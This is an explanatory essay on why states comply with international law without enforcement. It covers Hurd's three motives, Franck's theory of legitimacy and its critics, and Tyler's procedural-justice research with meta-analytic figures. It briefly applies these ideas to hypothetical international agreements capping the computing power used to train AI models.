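# Legitimacy, Procedural Fairness and Compliance in International Law, and What They Mean for AI Agreements

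## Why states keep agreements that no one can force on them

International law is the body of rules that states accept in their dealings with one another. Some of these rules are written in treaties, and others developed through long practice. Unlike the law inside a country, international law has no world government above the states and no police force that can arrest a government for breaking a treaty.

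Even so, states seem to keep most of these rules. The best-known statement of this is by Louis Henkin, an American lawyer who worked at the State Department before a long career at Columbia University. In *How Nations Behave* (1968, revised 1979), he wrote that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law" and nearly all their obligations nearly all the time. Scholars often omit the sentence's opening words, "It is probably the case", but Lori Damrosch quotes it in full in a memorial essay, *Louis Henkin (1917-2010)*.

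The hedge is justified because nobody can really count how often states obey. That would require knowing how many chances they had to disobey, and Simmons (1998) points out in *Compliance with International Agreements* that this total is far from clear. A state could be said to keep the rule against invasion once a day, once per neighbour, or once per crisis. Researchers who look at the same behaviour can disagree vehemently about whether law governs most of it. Court rulings are easier to count, but they are a skewed sample because governments that are willing to give way are the most likely to go to court.

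Still, skeptics of international law have accepted much of what Henkin observed. Simmons cites Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist (realists explain world politics mainly by power), who accepted that states had scrupulously observed international law in most instances over four centuries. Morgenthau attributed this to interests that happened to coincide, or to the balance of power. Henkin thought that states, even powerful ones, have a long-term interest in keeping the law when their short-term interests favor breaking it, but he admitted that they sometimes break it in a crisis. So the disagreement is much more about why states keep rules than about whether they do.

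### Coercion, self-interest and legitimacy

In his 1999 article *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, the political scientist Ian Hurd distinguishes three reasons why anyone might obey a rule. They apply to children in a classroom and members of a crime syndicate as much as to states.

One reason states obey rules is coercion. A state obeys because it fears punishment from a stronger power, and the rule matters only because it shows what will be punished. Hurd's example is the border between Iran and Iraq, which shifted during the 1970s and 1980s with the military balance between them. Some of the shifts came by treaty, but Hurd treats those treaties as products of the same balance. A system that relied on coercion would need enormous spending on surveillance and enforcement, and compliance would drop whenever the enforcer stopped watching.

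A state may also obey out of self-interest, because it has calculated that it will gain more by keeping the rule than by breaking it. Two countries that trade heavily might respect each other's territory because a war would wreck the trade. Coercion and self-interest are hard to tell apart because both involve weighing consequences. Hurd says that coercion leaves a state worse off than it was before the threat, while self-interested compliance leaves it better off than any other course open to it. The weakness of self-interest is that the state will keep the rule only as long as it benefits from doing so.

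States also keep agreements because of legitimacy, which Hurd defines as an actor's belief that a rule or institution ought to be obeyed. Canada could not stop an American invasion however much it spent on defence, yet the border has held. Hurd's explanation is that governments take most borders for granted, so they don't consider invading a neighbour. The example has been a little weaker since 2025, when President Trump talked openly of making Canada the fifty-first state, though through economic pressure rather than invasion. A state that believes it ought to obey a rule has made that rule part of its own idea of its interests. Hurd therefore rejects the popular test that looks for the power of legitimacy in cases where a state obeys against its interests, because a state that holds the belief no longer sees a conflict.

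Compliance counts as voluntary when no force, sanction or payment produces it. Both self-interest and legitimacy can lead to voluntary compliance, so it is easy to mistake one for the other.

In practice the motives are usually mixed. When a government leaves a weaker neighbour alone, its generals may fear the neighbour's allies, its trade ministry may fear for exports, and its diplomats may think conquest is wrong. All of them recommend keeping the troops at home, so an outsider sees the result but not the reasons for it. The motives can also change over time. Hurd thinks that most social arrangements start in coercion or self-interest and may gain legitimacy later.

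Hurd considers several ways to tell which motive leads a state to comply, and finds fault with each. A high rate of compliance does not help, because all three motives produce the same behaviour. Leaders' own explanations are suspect, since a leader may want to look like a good international citizen or like a hard-headed operator. Excuses are a bit more revealing, because a government that breaks a rule and then insists it complied is at least treating the rule as if it matters, but this may be lip service. One can also watch whether other powerful actors defend an institution under attack, though they too may act from fear or for gain.

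Hurd resorts to a process of elimination, testing whether coercion or self-interest alone could explain why states respect borders. If only coercion held borders in place, states would disappear often, because many borders are undefended or impossible to defend. Yet by Hurd's count in 1999, South Vietnam was the only recognised state eliminated by conquest since 1945. If only self-interest held borders in place, governments would constantly recalculate whether to respect their neighbours' sovereignty, and Hurd sees little sign that they do.

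The case against coercion as the explanation for compliance seems fairly strong, but the case against self-interest is weaker. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, note that it can serve one's own interest to treat an institution's rules as binding if judging each rule separately would lead to worse results. A state that reasoned this way once and then stopped calculating would look exactly like one that believed in the rule. Hurd concedes that none of the methods gives a strictly compelling answer. But it is just as hard to prove that a state acted from self-interest as to prove that it acted from a sense of legitimacy, so no one is entitled to assume self-interest by default.

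### Legitimacy as a belief and as a moral standard

Hurd uses "legitimacy" to mean the belief, among those who are supposed to obey a rule or institution, that they ought to obey it. Many people use the same word for a moral standard, meaning that an institution really does have the right to be obeyed, whatever anyone thinks. Buchanan and Keohane illustrate the difference with the World Trade Organization (WTO), which makes and applies the rules of global trade. People who quarrel over whether the WTO is legitimate typically disagree about whether it has the right to rule, not about how many people believe it does. A good survey could show how many people hold that belief, but it would not settle whether they are right.

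An institution can be believed legitimate without being morally legitimate. If every government in the world accepted some new international body, it would have legitimacy as a belief, at least among governments. Buchanan and Keohane deny that this would be enough for moral legitimacy, because many of the consenting governments are undemocratic and abuse the rights of their own citizens. In *You Can't Tell Me What to Do!*, Scherz takes up the moral question from the side of the state and asks when an international institution can bind a state at all. She argues that states may decide some matters for themselves, but not many, because most of what a state does affects its own citizens or people abroad. Scherz also warns that inferring legitimacy from a lack of protest overlooks power, since a weak state may keep quiet simply because complaining would get it nowhere.

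Governments act on what they think they owe, so an institution's right to be obeyed leads them to comply only if they believe it has that right. They can believe this without liking every rule. A club member who has agreed to the rules has a reason to follow even the ones she finds silly, and Buchanan and Keohane treat this kind of reason, which does not depend on a rule's content, as central to legitimacy. They also distinguish legitimacy from justice, because people disagree too much about what justice requires, and if everyone insisted on a perfectly just institution, there would be none to support.

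### Procedural and distributive fairness

Hurd says that belief in a rule's legitimacy can come from the rule's content, or from the procedure or source that produced it. Thomas Franck, an international lawyer, built a theory around the "compliance pull" of legitimate rules, the pressure to comply that comes from their legitimacy rather than from coercion.

Procedural fairness is fairness in how people make and apply a rule. It includes having a say, impartiality and consistency. Distributive fairness is fairness in how the rule shares out benefits and burdens. The 2022 *Glossary* of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, uses "equity" to cover both the sharing of costs and benefits and who takes part in decisions and controls them.

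Two countries that fish the same waters might negotiate on equal terms, let a neutral scientist set the total catch, and agree to give one of them 80 percent of the fish. The procedure would be fair, though people could dispute the division. If the stronger country instead announced a fifty-fifty split without asking the other, many people would call the division fair, but the weaker country might still resent the rule.

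A fair division can also mean different things. Druckman and Albin, who study peace agreements, use four principles: equality, proportionality, compensation and need. For the two fishing countries, equality might mean half each, and proportionality might mean shares that match the size of each fleet. Compensation might mean extra fish for a country whose waters the other had polluted, and need might favour the country whose people have little else to eat. Each country can sincerely defend the principle that suits it. They may find it easier to agree on who should decide, and how, than on which principle is right.

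### Compliance, effectiveness and depth

Compliance means that behaviour matches what a rule requires, whatever the reason. It is not a measure of whether a treaty works, as simple arithmetic can show.

Suppose three countries emit 100, 80 and 60 million tonnes of some pollutant a year, and would go on doing so without a treaty. They sign one that caps each country at 120 million tonnes. All three comply fully from the first day, but the treaty has no effect on their total emissions, which stay at 240 million tonnes.

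Now suppose the cap is 50 million tonnes. The first country gets down to 70, the second to 60 and the third to 50. Only one of the three complies, but total emissions have fallen from 240 to 180. Effectiveness is the change in behaviour that a rule causes, which here is a cut of 60 million tonnes. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) measure an agreement's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, not by how far they actually do. By that measure, the second treaty has a depth of 90 million tonnes (required cuts of 50, 30 and 10), and the first has a depth of zero.

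Some real treaties have required little that states were not already doing. According to Raustiala (2000), *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, the whaling treaties for most of their history set total quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch, so compliance looked almost perfect even though the treaties changed almost nothing. Even the compliance turned out to be doubtful, since evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch figures. Meyer (2014), *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, describes a similar case under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which measured cuts against emissions in 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed. By the time Russia ratified, its emissions had already fallen enormously for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

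A law can also change behavior when it is not fully obeyed, and Raustiala gives examples from inside the United States. Los Angeles failed for decades to meet federal air standards. In the late 1980s it could break the ozone limit on 180 days in a year, and by 1999 the official estimate was under 60. Other causes may have helped, but it would be odd to conclude that the law had no effect because the city was still in breach. Most drivers exceed speed limits, yet the limits seem to slow traffic. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, the share of motorists above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 percent in the first few months. That suggests the old limit had restrained a small group of drivers and made little difference to most.

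Meyer thinks this pattern may be common in international law. A government may join a treaty knowing that the country will fall short for years, because it wants the treaty to put pressure on whoever governs next. Behaviour can then improve a good deal while the compliance record still looks poor.

This makes Henkin's observation harder to interpret. Raustiala points out that it fits equally well with the view that international law is insignificant, because if the rules mirror what states already do, compliance will be perfect even though the rules have no effect. Downs and colleagues compare treaties to the programme of a school orchestra. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make as few mistakes as before because it has switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn. States also choose which treaties to join, so there may be a selection effect in which they join mainly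 the agreements they would have kept anyway.

Measuring a treaty's effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Downs and colleagues suggest using conditions at the time of signing as the baseline, or projecting the earlier trend forward, though they call both methods crude. A recession just after signing would be enough to make a treaty that asked for very little look like a success.

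### Why AI agreements raise the question

An AI agreement is a commitment among states, or between states and companies, that limits or steers the development or use of artificial intelligence. Suppose the leading AI powers agreed to cap the computing power that a developer may use to train a single model. No authority stands above those powers to punish a breach. They could punish one another, but would harm themselves somewhat by doing so, and smaller states could do little to any of them. Each power might gain from shared restraint, but it might also gain from pressing ahead while the others held back. Compliance may therefore depend a good deal on whether governments and companies think they ought to keep to the cap. That could depend on whether they had a say in it and whether they think it shares the burden fairly. The level of the cap also matters, because if it is above the amount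 any developer planned to use, they will all comply without changing how they train models.

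## Thomas Franck's theory: what gives a rule its pull toward compliance

A government may feel obliged to follow one rule but not another, even though both are in treaties it has signed. Thomas Franck, who taught international law at New York University, tried to explain why. In *Legitimacy in the International System*, Franck (1988) wrote, "The surprising thing about international law is that nations ever obey its strictures". He was most struck by cases where they obey against their short-term interest.

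His main example came from the Persian Gulf, where the US Navy was protecting American-flagged ships during the Iran-Iraq War. Early in 1988 the Defense Department learned that a ship was carrying Chinese-made Silkworm missiles to Iran, and it asked for permission to stop the delivery. The State Department objected that a search and seizure on the high seas would amount to a blockade, and so to an act of war against Iran. The navy let the missiles through, although nobody could have prevented it from seizing them. Franck thought the US held back at least partly because of the standing of the rules on neutrality, which the State Department described as well understood, old, and part of a consistent body of law on war.

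In Franck's 1988 article, a rule has legitimacy when the states it addresses perceive that it came about "in accordance with right process". Right process includes correct voting or signature, as well as how well the rule is drafted, how old it is and how it fits with other rules. Franck's book *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990) extended the idea to institutions and how they operate. According to *Book Review* (2006), a critical essay on the book, he added to the definition that legitimacy "itself exerts a pull toward compliance". The addition caused trouble later, because the definition now contained the effect that Franck wanted to explain.

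The pull varies in strength and competes with other forces. A government may feel it strongly and still break the rule for a quick, decisive advantage. Franck named four properties that strengthen the pull: determinacy, symbolic validation, coherence and adherence.

### Determinacy

Determinacy is how clear a rule's requirements are to those bound by it. Officials need to know what a rule requires before they can comply, but Franck was more interested in how governments excuse noncompliance. Few governments like to break an accepted rule openly, so a government that wants to escape one will usually interpret it in its own favour, and a vague text makes this easy.

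Franck compares two definitions of the continental shelf, the seabed off a coast whose resources belong to the coastal state. The 1958 convention set the limit of the shelf at a depth of 200 metres, or deeper wherever exploitation was possible. The shelf therefore grew whenever drilling technology improved, and it was hard to say which claims were excessive. In *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* (1995), Franck says that in a sense the convention established no rule at all. The definition in the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention is much longer and more complicated. It takes the shelf out to the edge of the continental margin or to 200 nautical miles from the coast, with tests for the thickness of the sediment and outer limits such as 100 nautical miles beyond the line where the water is 2,500 metres deep. But a surveyor can apply it, so a rule can be complicated and still be determinate.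 Franck admits that the vagueness of the 1958 definition was useful, because it let negotiators leave their disagreements unresolved and left room for new technology.

His other case is Nicaragua's 1984 suit against the United States in the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, over attacks that included the mining of its harbours. The United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction in 1946 with an exception called the Connally reservation, which kept out domestic matters "as determined by the United States". Its literal wording let Washington declare the mining a domestic matter and end the case. Government lawyers considered doing so but decided against it. Instead, they argued that the dispute was political, that the Security Council and the Organization of American States were already dealing with it, and that Nicaragua had never properly accepted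 the court's jurisdiction. The court rejected these arguments, and in 1986 the United States lost on the merits too.

Franck's explanation is that no lawyer wanted to tell fifteen judges that bombing another country's harbours was a domestic affair. He says a rule has determinacy when an argument based on it becomes laughable.

This is decent evidence that a clear term can deprive a government of an excuse, even one the text seems to allow, but poor evidence that clarity makes governments obey. The United States had already mined the harbours, it walked out of the case in January 1985, and it never carried out the judgment. The lawyers may also have expected to lose the argument. Franck himself had written that the reservation probably carried an implied requirement of good faith.

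### Simple rules and subtle rules

A very clear rule can lose respect by producing absurd results. If drafters add exceptions to prevent this, governments that want to evade the rule can claim that an exception applies. Franck called this the paradox of the idiot rule and the sophist rule.

The law on hijacking shows the trouble with simple rules. Under a 1970 treaty, a state that finds a hijacker on its territory must extradite or prosecute, whatever the motive. An East German later forced a Polish airliner to fly to West Berlin. Because of Berlin's postwar status, he was tried in an American court, under West German law, before a jury of West Berliners. The jury acquitted him of hijacking and convicted him only of taking a hostage, and the judge released him after the nine months he had already served. In Franck's reading, a jury that refuses to convict in such a case adds an unwritten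 exception to the rule.

Drafters could write the exception into the rule. During the talks on a 1979 treaty against hostage-taking, some delegations wanted to protect only "innocent" hostages. Guinea's delegate offered Ian Smith, who led the white minority government of Rhodesia, as an example of a guilty one. But most hostage-takers could make a similar claim about their victims. The old doctrine of just war has the same weakness. Many people find its distinction morally attractive, but during the Cold War both the United States and the Soviet Union used it to justify supporting armed movements against the other's allies.

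Franck counts a process for settling doubtful cases as part of determinacy, so a subtle rule can still be clear enough if states accept someone's authority to apply it. Tanzania tried this in the hostage talks with an exemption limited to national liberation movements that the UN or a regional organisation had recognised. The 1982 convention also relies on such an authority in places. Where the continental shelves of two neighbours overlap, it calls only for an equitable solution, and courts have had to work out what that means.

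But states can often refuse to accept the umpire, as the United States did in its dispute with Nicaragua. A flat cap on the computing power used to train an AI model would raise the same problem. It might block a harmless weather model and let through a dangerous small one. An exemption for "safe" models would help little until states agreed on who decides what is safe.

### Symbolic validation

Franck's second property is symbolic validation, which consists of signals, such as ritual or a long history, that a rule has authority. These signals remind a government that the rule is part of a larger order, so breaking it seems to put more than the rule itself at risk. Franck compares old rules to the beams of an old house, which people hesitate to remove because they may be holding up the roof.

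UN peacekeepers are Franck's most striking example. They have stood between hostile forces in Kashmir, Cyprus and the Golan Heights with few weapons or none, and could not have defended themselves if fighting had resumed. Franck believes that their blue and white helmets and arm bands restrained the armies far more than their weapons could. He adds that the emblems work only where both sides have decided to stop fighting, and that they lose value whenever peacekeepers get drawn into combat. The first condition weakens his example considerably, since armies that want a truce have their own reasons not to shoot at the people watching it. In July 1995, the year the book came out, Bosnian Serb forces overran Srebrenica although Dutch peacekeepers were guarding it.

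Diplomatic immunity is probably the stronger case. An ambassador arrives with an old-fashioned title and presents credentials in a ceremony, and from then on an insult to the ambassador counts as an insult to the state. Franck noticed that communist governments performed these rituals as faithfully as royal courts did. When Iran's revolutionary government backed the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the Security Council and the International Court both defended the rule. Iran complained that the embassy had earlier helped SAVAK, the Shah's brutal secret police, but neither body would consider whether this might excuse the hostage-taking.

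During the Tehran hostage crisis, the rule protecting diplomats influenced other states, but Iran still held the hostages for 444 days. Britain's conduct in 1984 is better evidence of the rule's pull toward compliance. After someone inside the Libyan embassy in London shot and killed a policewoman, Britain broke off relations with Libya but let everyone in the building go home, as the rules required.

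New rules start at a disadvantage here. Franck cites the American international lawyer Oscar Schachter on the UN commission that drafts new legal texts. Governments accept the commission's work more readily when it is presented as a record of existing practice than as new law, although the UN Charter authorises both. A new rule can partly offset this disadvantage if it gains standing from a respected source, such as a widely ratified treaty or a nearly unanimous judgment of the International Court.

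### Coherence

A rule is coherent when it treats like cases alike and fits the general principles of the legal system. Franck takes part of this idea from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin writes that even if he thought it wrong to hold manufacturers liable for accidents that were not their fault, he would rather see the makers of both cars and washing machines held liable than only one of them. Franck's own example is a plan to cancel the debts of poor countries whose names begin with the letters A to M. The law does not allocate benefits by the alphabet anywhere else, and a debtor further down the alphabet would have no reason to respect the scheme. A government that sees others getting arbitrary exemptions can also easily justify granting itself one.

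But a coherent rule need not be uniform. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 treaty that preceded the WTO, required members to extend any trade advantage they gave one member to all the others. Franck argues that applying this rule strictly would have hurt about fifty of the poorer members. The members therefore adopted a scheme that allows rich countries to admit goods from poor countries on better terms for a time. Franck calls this exception coherent, even though it contradicts the equal-treatment rule, because it rests on a general standard, serves the treaty's purpose of increasing trade for all, and resembles exceptions elsewhere, such as the lower dues for the UN's poorest members.

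Coherence can have some force as a requirement, even though a skilful lawyer can find a principle behind almost any exception. In 2004 India won a WTO case against the European Communities, which had given extra preferences to a closed list of countries fighting the drug trade. The judges accepted that donors could treat developing countries differently, but only if countries in the same position got the same treatment.

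### Adherence

Coherence is about how a rule connects to other rules, while adherence is about how it connects to the accepted higher rules on how states make, interpret and apply law. For example, the rule that a state's territorial sea extends twelve miles is an ordinary rule, and the rules about what counts as a valid treaty are higher rules. Two states may keep a private bargain made outside any such structure, but Franck expects a stronger pull toward compliance from a rule backed by the whole legal system.

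He illustrates this with the rule that treaties bind, which lawyers call *pacta sunt servanda*. The rule's force does not come from states' agreement to it, although the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does contain it. If agreement were the source, a state that never ratified the convention could ignore all its treaties. The United States has never ratified it, and nobody thinks American treaties are optional. Agreement also fails as an explanation because a promise to keep promises has no force unless promises already bind.

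Franck concludes that the duty to keep treaties cannot rest on consent. Drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, he says the duty comes with membership in the community of states. A new state gains the obligation to keep treaties along with the capacity to make them.

A dispute in 1988 tested this. Congress had passed a law requiring the Palestine Liberation Organization's observer mission to the UN in New York to close, although the United States had an agreement with the UN about its headquarters. The International Court, including its American judge, Stephen Schwebel, held unanimously that international law prevails over domestic law. A federal court in New York then ruled that the act did not apply to the mission, which stayed open. Franck also notes that Security Council resolutions begin with long recitals of Charter articles and earlier resolutions. The drafters use these to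 show the rule's ancestry to the governments that have to follow it.

### From legitimacy to fairness

None of the four properties measures whether a rule distributes benefits and burdens justly. Franck left justice out deliberately and explained why in the last chapter of his 1990 book. He was asking what makes states obey, and an unjust rule can still have a strong pull toward compliance. A landlord in Geneva who cannot collect rent from a diplomat has a fair complaint, but governments uphold the diplomat's immunity anyway. Justice is also harder to agree on than procedure, as the two fishing countries would have found.

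In his 1995 book, Franck widened his question from legitimacy to fairness, which he treats as a combination of legitimacy and distributive justice. He wrote that international lawyers had long spent their energy proving that their subject was really law and, having succeeded, could now ask whether that law was fair. Legitimacy, which rests on right process, serves a community's need for order, while justice serves its need for change. Franck compares the mixture to a good Bordeaux, whose makers disagree intensely about how much Merlot to add to the Cabernet.

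The two ingredients often conflict. A treaty that promises "fair compensation" for seized property invites argument about who deserves what, and is less determinate than one that names a sum. Judges who bend a rigid rule to reach a just result may appear to be imposing their own opinions, but if they never bend it, clearly unjust results will also damage confidence in the process. Franck thought people could manage this conflict through persuasive argument but not resolve it. His model for managing it was the trade preferences for poor countries.

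Franck's evidence that fairness influences states is thin. He observes that negotiators who appeal to fairness are usually understood, which shows that diplomats know how to talk about fairness but not that it changes what their governments do. He also relies on Tom Tyler's research into why Americans obey the law, though governments may not behave like the citizens Tyler studied. Harold Koh, a lawyer at Yale, complained that Franck never explained how a government comes to adopt a sense of fairness.

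### What "legitimacy" refers to

Some eminent lawyers would rather do without the word "legitimacy". James Crawford, later a judge at the International Court, objected to its "fuzziness". Martti Koskenniemi, one of the field's best-known critics, wrote in a review of Franck's 1990 book that we do not know whether legitimacy is a property of rules, of psychology or of behaviour.

Thomas (2013), in *The Concept of Legitimacy and International Law*, concedes that people use the word "legitimacy" carelessly and tries to sort out its meanings. He distinguishes legitimacy as a belief, which he calls social, from legitimacy as a moral standard and from legal legitimacy, which implies a legal duty to accept something. An independent commission called NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo "illegal but legitimate", which makes sense only if the two words refer to different standards. He also separates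 the object of legitimacy (what is legitimate), its subject (for whom) and its basis (on what grounds).

In Franck's theory, the object of legitimacy is a rule or institution, the subject is the states it addresses, and the basis is right process. The subject seems the weakest part, because a state's perceptions are those of its officials, who can disagree. In the Silkworm affair, two departments of one government wanted opposite things. Franck also uses "legitimacy" inconsistently. He defines it as a perception, yet adherence, one of his indicators of it, is close to legal validity, which a rule can have without anyone noticing. Dencho Georgiev, a Bulgarian lawyer, objected at the time that legitimacy ordinarily means actually conforming to right process, regardless of what anyone perceives.

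Thomas replies to the sceptics that legitimacy can be a useful concept even when people use it loosely, because it identifies a motive for compliance other than coercion, self-interest and habit. People who use the term should still say which sense they mean. Franck's theory is defensible if we read legitimacy in the social sense, as the belief that a rule is legitimate, and treat his four properties as likely causes of that belief.

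### Whether legal texts can be clear enough

Koskenniemi's more radical objection would undercut determinacy altogether. In *From Apology to Utopia* (1989) he argues that international lawyers can defend a rule in two ways. If they say that states have accepted it, the rule looks like an apology for whatever states want. If they appeal to something above states, such as justice, it looks utopian. Each defence is open to attack from the other side, so lawyers keep moving between them. According to a summary on Critical Legal Thinking, a website for critical scholarship, governments can therefore invoke international law to justify any behaviour.

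Hernandez (2015), in *The Determinability of Law*, replies that lawyers cannot in practice say whatever they like, because they belong to a community with shared habits of interpretation and must argue in a form that the wider community accepts. Meier (2021), in *Indeterminacy of International Law?*, began by defending Koskenniemi's indeterminacy thesis and ended by rejecting it. He holds that legal meaning comes entirely from what lawyers, judges, diplomats and politicians do, and that their practice makes many cases easy.

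The Connally episode fits this reply well. The text alone let the United States decide for itself what was domestic, but a shared understanding among lawyers made the claim laughable. If practice supplies the clarity, however, determinacy does not belong to the text alone, and even a carefully drafted rule on an unfamiliar subject will be less determinate until a practice develops.

Georgiev had a related worry about new rules, which tend to begin as disputed and indeterminate. If this makes them illegitimate, governments may wait for others to obey first. Franck could answer that he is describing which rules pull governments toward compliance, and that even a worthy new rule may well do so weakly.

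### Whether interests explain the same cases

Robert Keohane, the political scientist who wrote with Buchanan on global institutions, asks what we would see if legitimacy had no effect. States would still make many agreements and keep nearly all of them if governments judged their interests well, a few powerful states had written most of the rules, and everybody wanted to follow many of the rules as long as others did.

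Self-interest could also explain Franck's own cases. The State Department warned that seizing the Silkworms would turn the United States from a neutral into a belligerent, could end its role as a go-between in peace talks, and would weaken rules of war that benefit every state. A calculating government would care about all of these consequences. Diplomatic immunity looks similar. According to Franck's notes, the State Department opposed a 1987 bill to let American courts try foreign diplomats for violent crimes. It said the bill would breach international obligations, but also that it would harm American interests abroad and invite other countries to do the same or worse.

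In Franck's defence, some of these interests exist only because other governments take the rules seriously. Neutral status, for example, is worth protecting because others treat a neutral differently from a belligerent. Keohane also grants that his own side argues carelessly, since it is easy to infer a state's interests from its actions and then use those interests to explain the same actions. Institutions can change what governments think their interests are, too. The Silkworm case probably involved both motives, but the published account does not show how much each mattered.

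Habit may also explain compliance. *Book Review* cites the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who think that organisations often follow established patterns with very little thought. They might then keep following an old rule simply because nobody has reconsidered it, without believing in its authority.

### Measuring legitimacy without counting obedience

Franck wrote in 1988 that a rule's power to pull states toward compliance "is its index of legitimacy". Keohane pointed out that this is circular, because legitimacy explains the pull and the pull is also how we detect legitimacy. Georgiev saw a similar danger. The easiest way to measure pull is to check whether states comply, but by that test a rule would become illegitimate merely because governments ignored it.

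Franck had partly anticipated this. He said to look at a state's discomfort when it breaks a rule, and not just at whether it obeys. Violators tend to lie about what they have done, and the Soviet Union had much to explain after it invaded Afghanistan. This helps, because observers can then detect a legitimate rule's pull even when a state breaks the rule. But discomfort is still an effect of the pull. A government may also feel discomfort because it fears sanctions or bad publicity, so its discomfort does not reveal what it believes.

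For a better measure, several people who had not seen the compliance record could grade a set of rules for the four properties: clarity, pedigree, consistency and legal backing. Researchers could separately ask officials whether they think their government ought to follow each rule, preferably before any crisis arises. They would then compare compliance among rules that demand similar sacrifices and carry similar penalties. If the rules with high grades had no better record than the others, that would count against the theory. Researchers could also compare compliance with a single rule before and after its text changed, as the text on the continental shelf did between 1958 and 1982, although much else changed in those years.

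One of Franck's own examples suggests that the result might not favour him. He says that the rule against sending spies abroad disguised as diplomats has almost no pull, and therefore very little legitimacy. But the rule should score well on at least three of the four properties. It is fairly clear, since the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations lists what diplomats may do and espionage is not on the list. The treaty is widely ratified, and the rule belongs to the same long-established body of law as diplomatic immunity. A defender might say that the rule lacks coherence because states apply it so unevenly, but the main evidence of uneven application is that states keep breaking the rule.

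## How fair procedures make people obey, and how strong the evidence is

Tom Tyler, whose research Franck relied on, is an American psychologist who studies why people obey the police and the courts. Individuals are much easier to study than governments because researchers can interview thousands of them, change how officials treat them, and pay them to play games under rules the players choose.

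### Control, standing and shortcuts

A driver who disputes a speeding fine and loses may be more willing to pay, and perhaps to slow down afterwards, if the hearing seemed fair. *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?* (Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk, 2024) takes three explanations for this from social psychology.

John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who compared courtroom procedures in the 1970s, thought people wanted control. A driver who can present her own evidence has some influence over the result and shares some responsibility for it. She may be content to let the judge decide as long as she can make her case.

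Allan Lind and Tyler (1988) put more weight on what people learn about their place in the group from how they are treated. A judge who listens politely confirms that the driver is a full member of the community. If he cuts her off, she may feel that she doesn't count, even if the fine is the same.

Kees van den Bos and his colleagues (1998) described fairness as a shortcut for people who lack information. A driver in court can't easily find out whether the judge is honest, or what fines other drivers received. But she can see whether he heard both sides, and she may judge everything else about him from that.

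These explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions. If people only wanted control, a chance to speak after the decision would not make the procedure seem fairer to them. In a 1990 experiment, Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students comment on a work target before the experimenter set it, let others comment only once it was final, and gave a third group no chance to comment. Students who commented beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, those who commented afterward rated it lower, and those who could not comment rated it lowest. So control and standing both seem to matter. If people use fairness as a shortcut for judging an authority, it should matter most to those who know little about the authority and less to those who have watched it for years. An official could also exploit the shortcut by holding a careful hearing after privately deciding the outcome.

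Tyler linked these ideas in a causal chain, in which fair treatment by the police and courts leads people to see those authorities as legitimate, and this belief leads them to obey even when nobody is likely to catch them. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divide the belief into a sense of obligation to obey and a general trust in the authorities. They also warn that threats can weaken people's own commitment to a rule, so an authority that relies on punishment might end up needing more of it.

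### Tyler's interviews in Chicago

The best-known evidence for the chain comes from Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). In 1984 interviewers telephoned 1,575 Chicago residents, and a year later they interviewed a random 804 of them again. They asked people what they thought of the city's police and courts, whether they had dealt with either in the past year, and how far they obeyed everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and illegal parking.

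People who regarded the authorities as legitimate were more likely to say that they obeyed the law, and people who judged the procedures to be fair tended to see the authorities as more legitimate. With the second round of interviews, Tyler could check whether people whose attitudes had changed also behaved differently. He concluded that people care less about winning than about having neutral, honest authorities who let them state their views and treat them with dignity. He saw this as a challenge to theories that explain obedience by self-interest.

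Tyler also compared legitimacy with people's estimates of the risk of punishment and with their own sense of right and wrong. He reports in *Obeying the Law in America* that both legitimacy and morality influenced compliance. Morality does little to make people obey some laws, because many Americans see nothing wrong with copying software or ignoring parking rules. The belief that one ought to obey the authorities can probably make the most difference with such laws.

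The study's weakness is that the same people described both their attitudes and their behaviour. Someone who wants to sound like a good citizen will praise the courts and deny speeding, which would link the two answers even if neither attitude nor behaviour had affected the other. The evidence on personal experience also comes from a smaller sample than the headline numbers, since only 291 people in the second round had recently dealt with the police or courts.

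### How strong the links are across many studies

Researchers have since repeated Tyler's questions in many countries. *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* (Walters and Bolger, 2018) combined 64 studies covering about 112,000 people. Its results are correlations, where 0 means two things are unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly.

| Relationship | All studies | Studies that followed people over time |
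|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness and legitimacy | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Legitimacy and compliance | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Perceived fairness and compliance | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Across all the studies, fairness and legitimacy share about 22 percent of their variation, but legitimacy and compliance share only 2 percent, and fairness and compliance 1 percent. So people who think the police are fair also tend to think they are legitimate, but knowing either opinion barely helps predict who breaks the law.

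Even the 0.47 may be too high. Surveys usually measure legitimacy partly by asking whether people trust the police, and someone who dislikes the police will probably rate them low on every question. The correlation between legitimacy and compliance also varies a lot by country. In the 2010 European Social Survey, it was 0.17 in Ireland and Spain but almost exactly zero in Bulgaria and Ukraine.

The studies that followed people over time fit Tyler's chain better. Walters and Bolger used them to estimate how much of fairness's influence on compliance passes through legitimacy. The path from fairness to legitimacy had a strength of 0.32 and the path from legitimacy to compliance 0.22, and they found no direct path from fairness to compliance. Multiplying the two paths gives an indirect effect of about 0.07. If compliance were scored like IQ, a person who rated the authorities one standard deviation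 fairer than average would score about one point higher. The estimate is based on only 12 samples, and Walters and Bolger found it odd that legitimacy predicted compliance better over time than at a single moment, since the reverse is normal.

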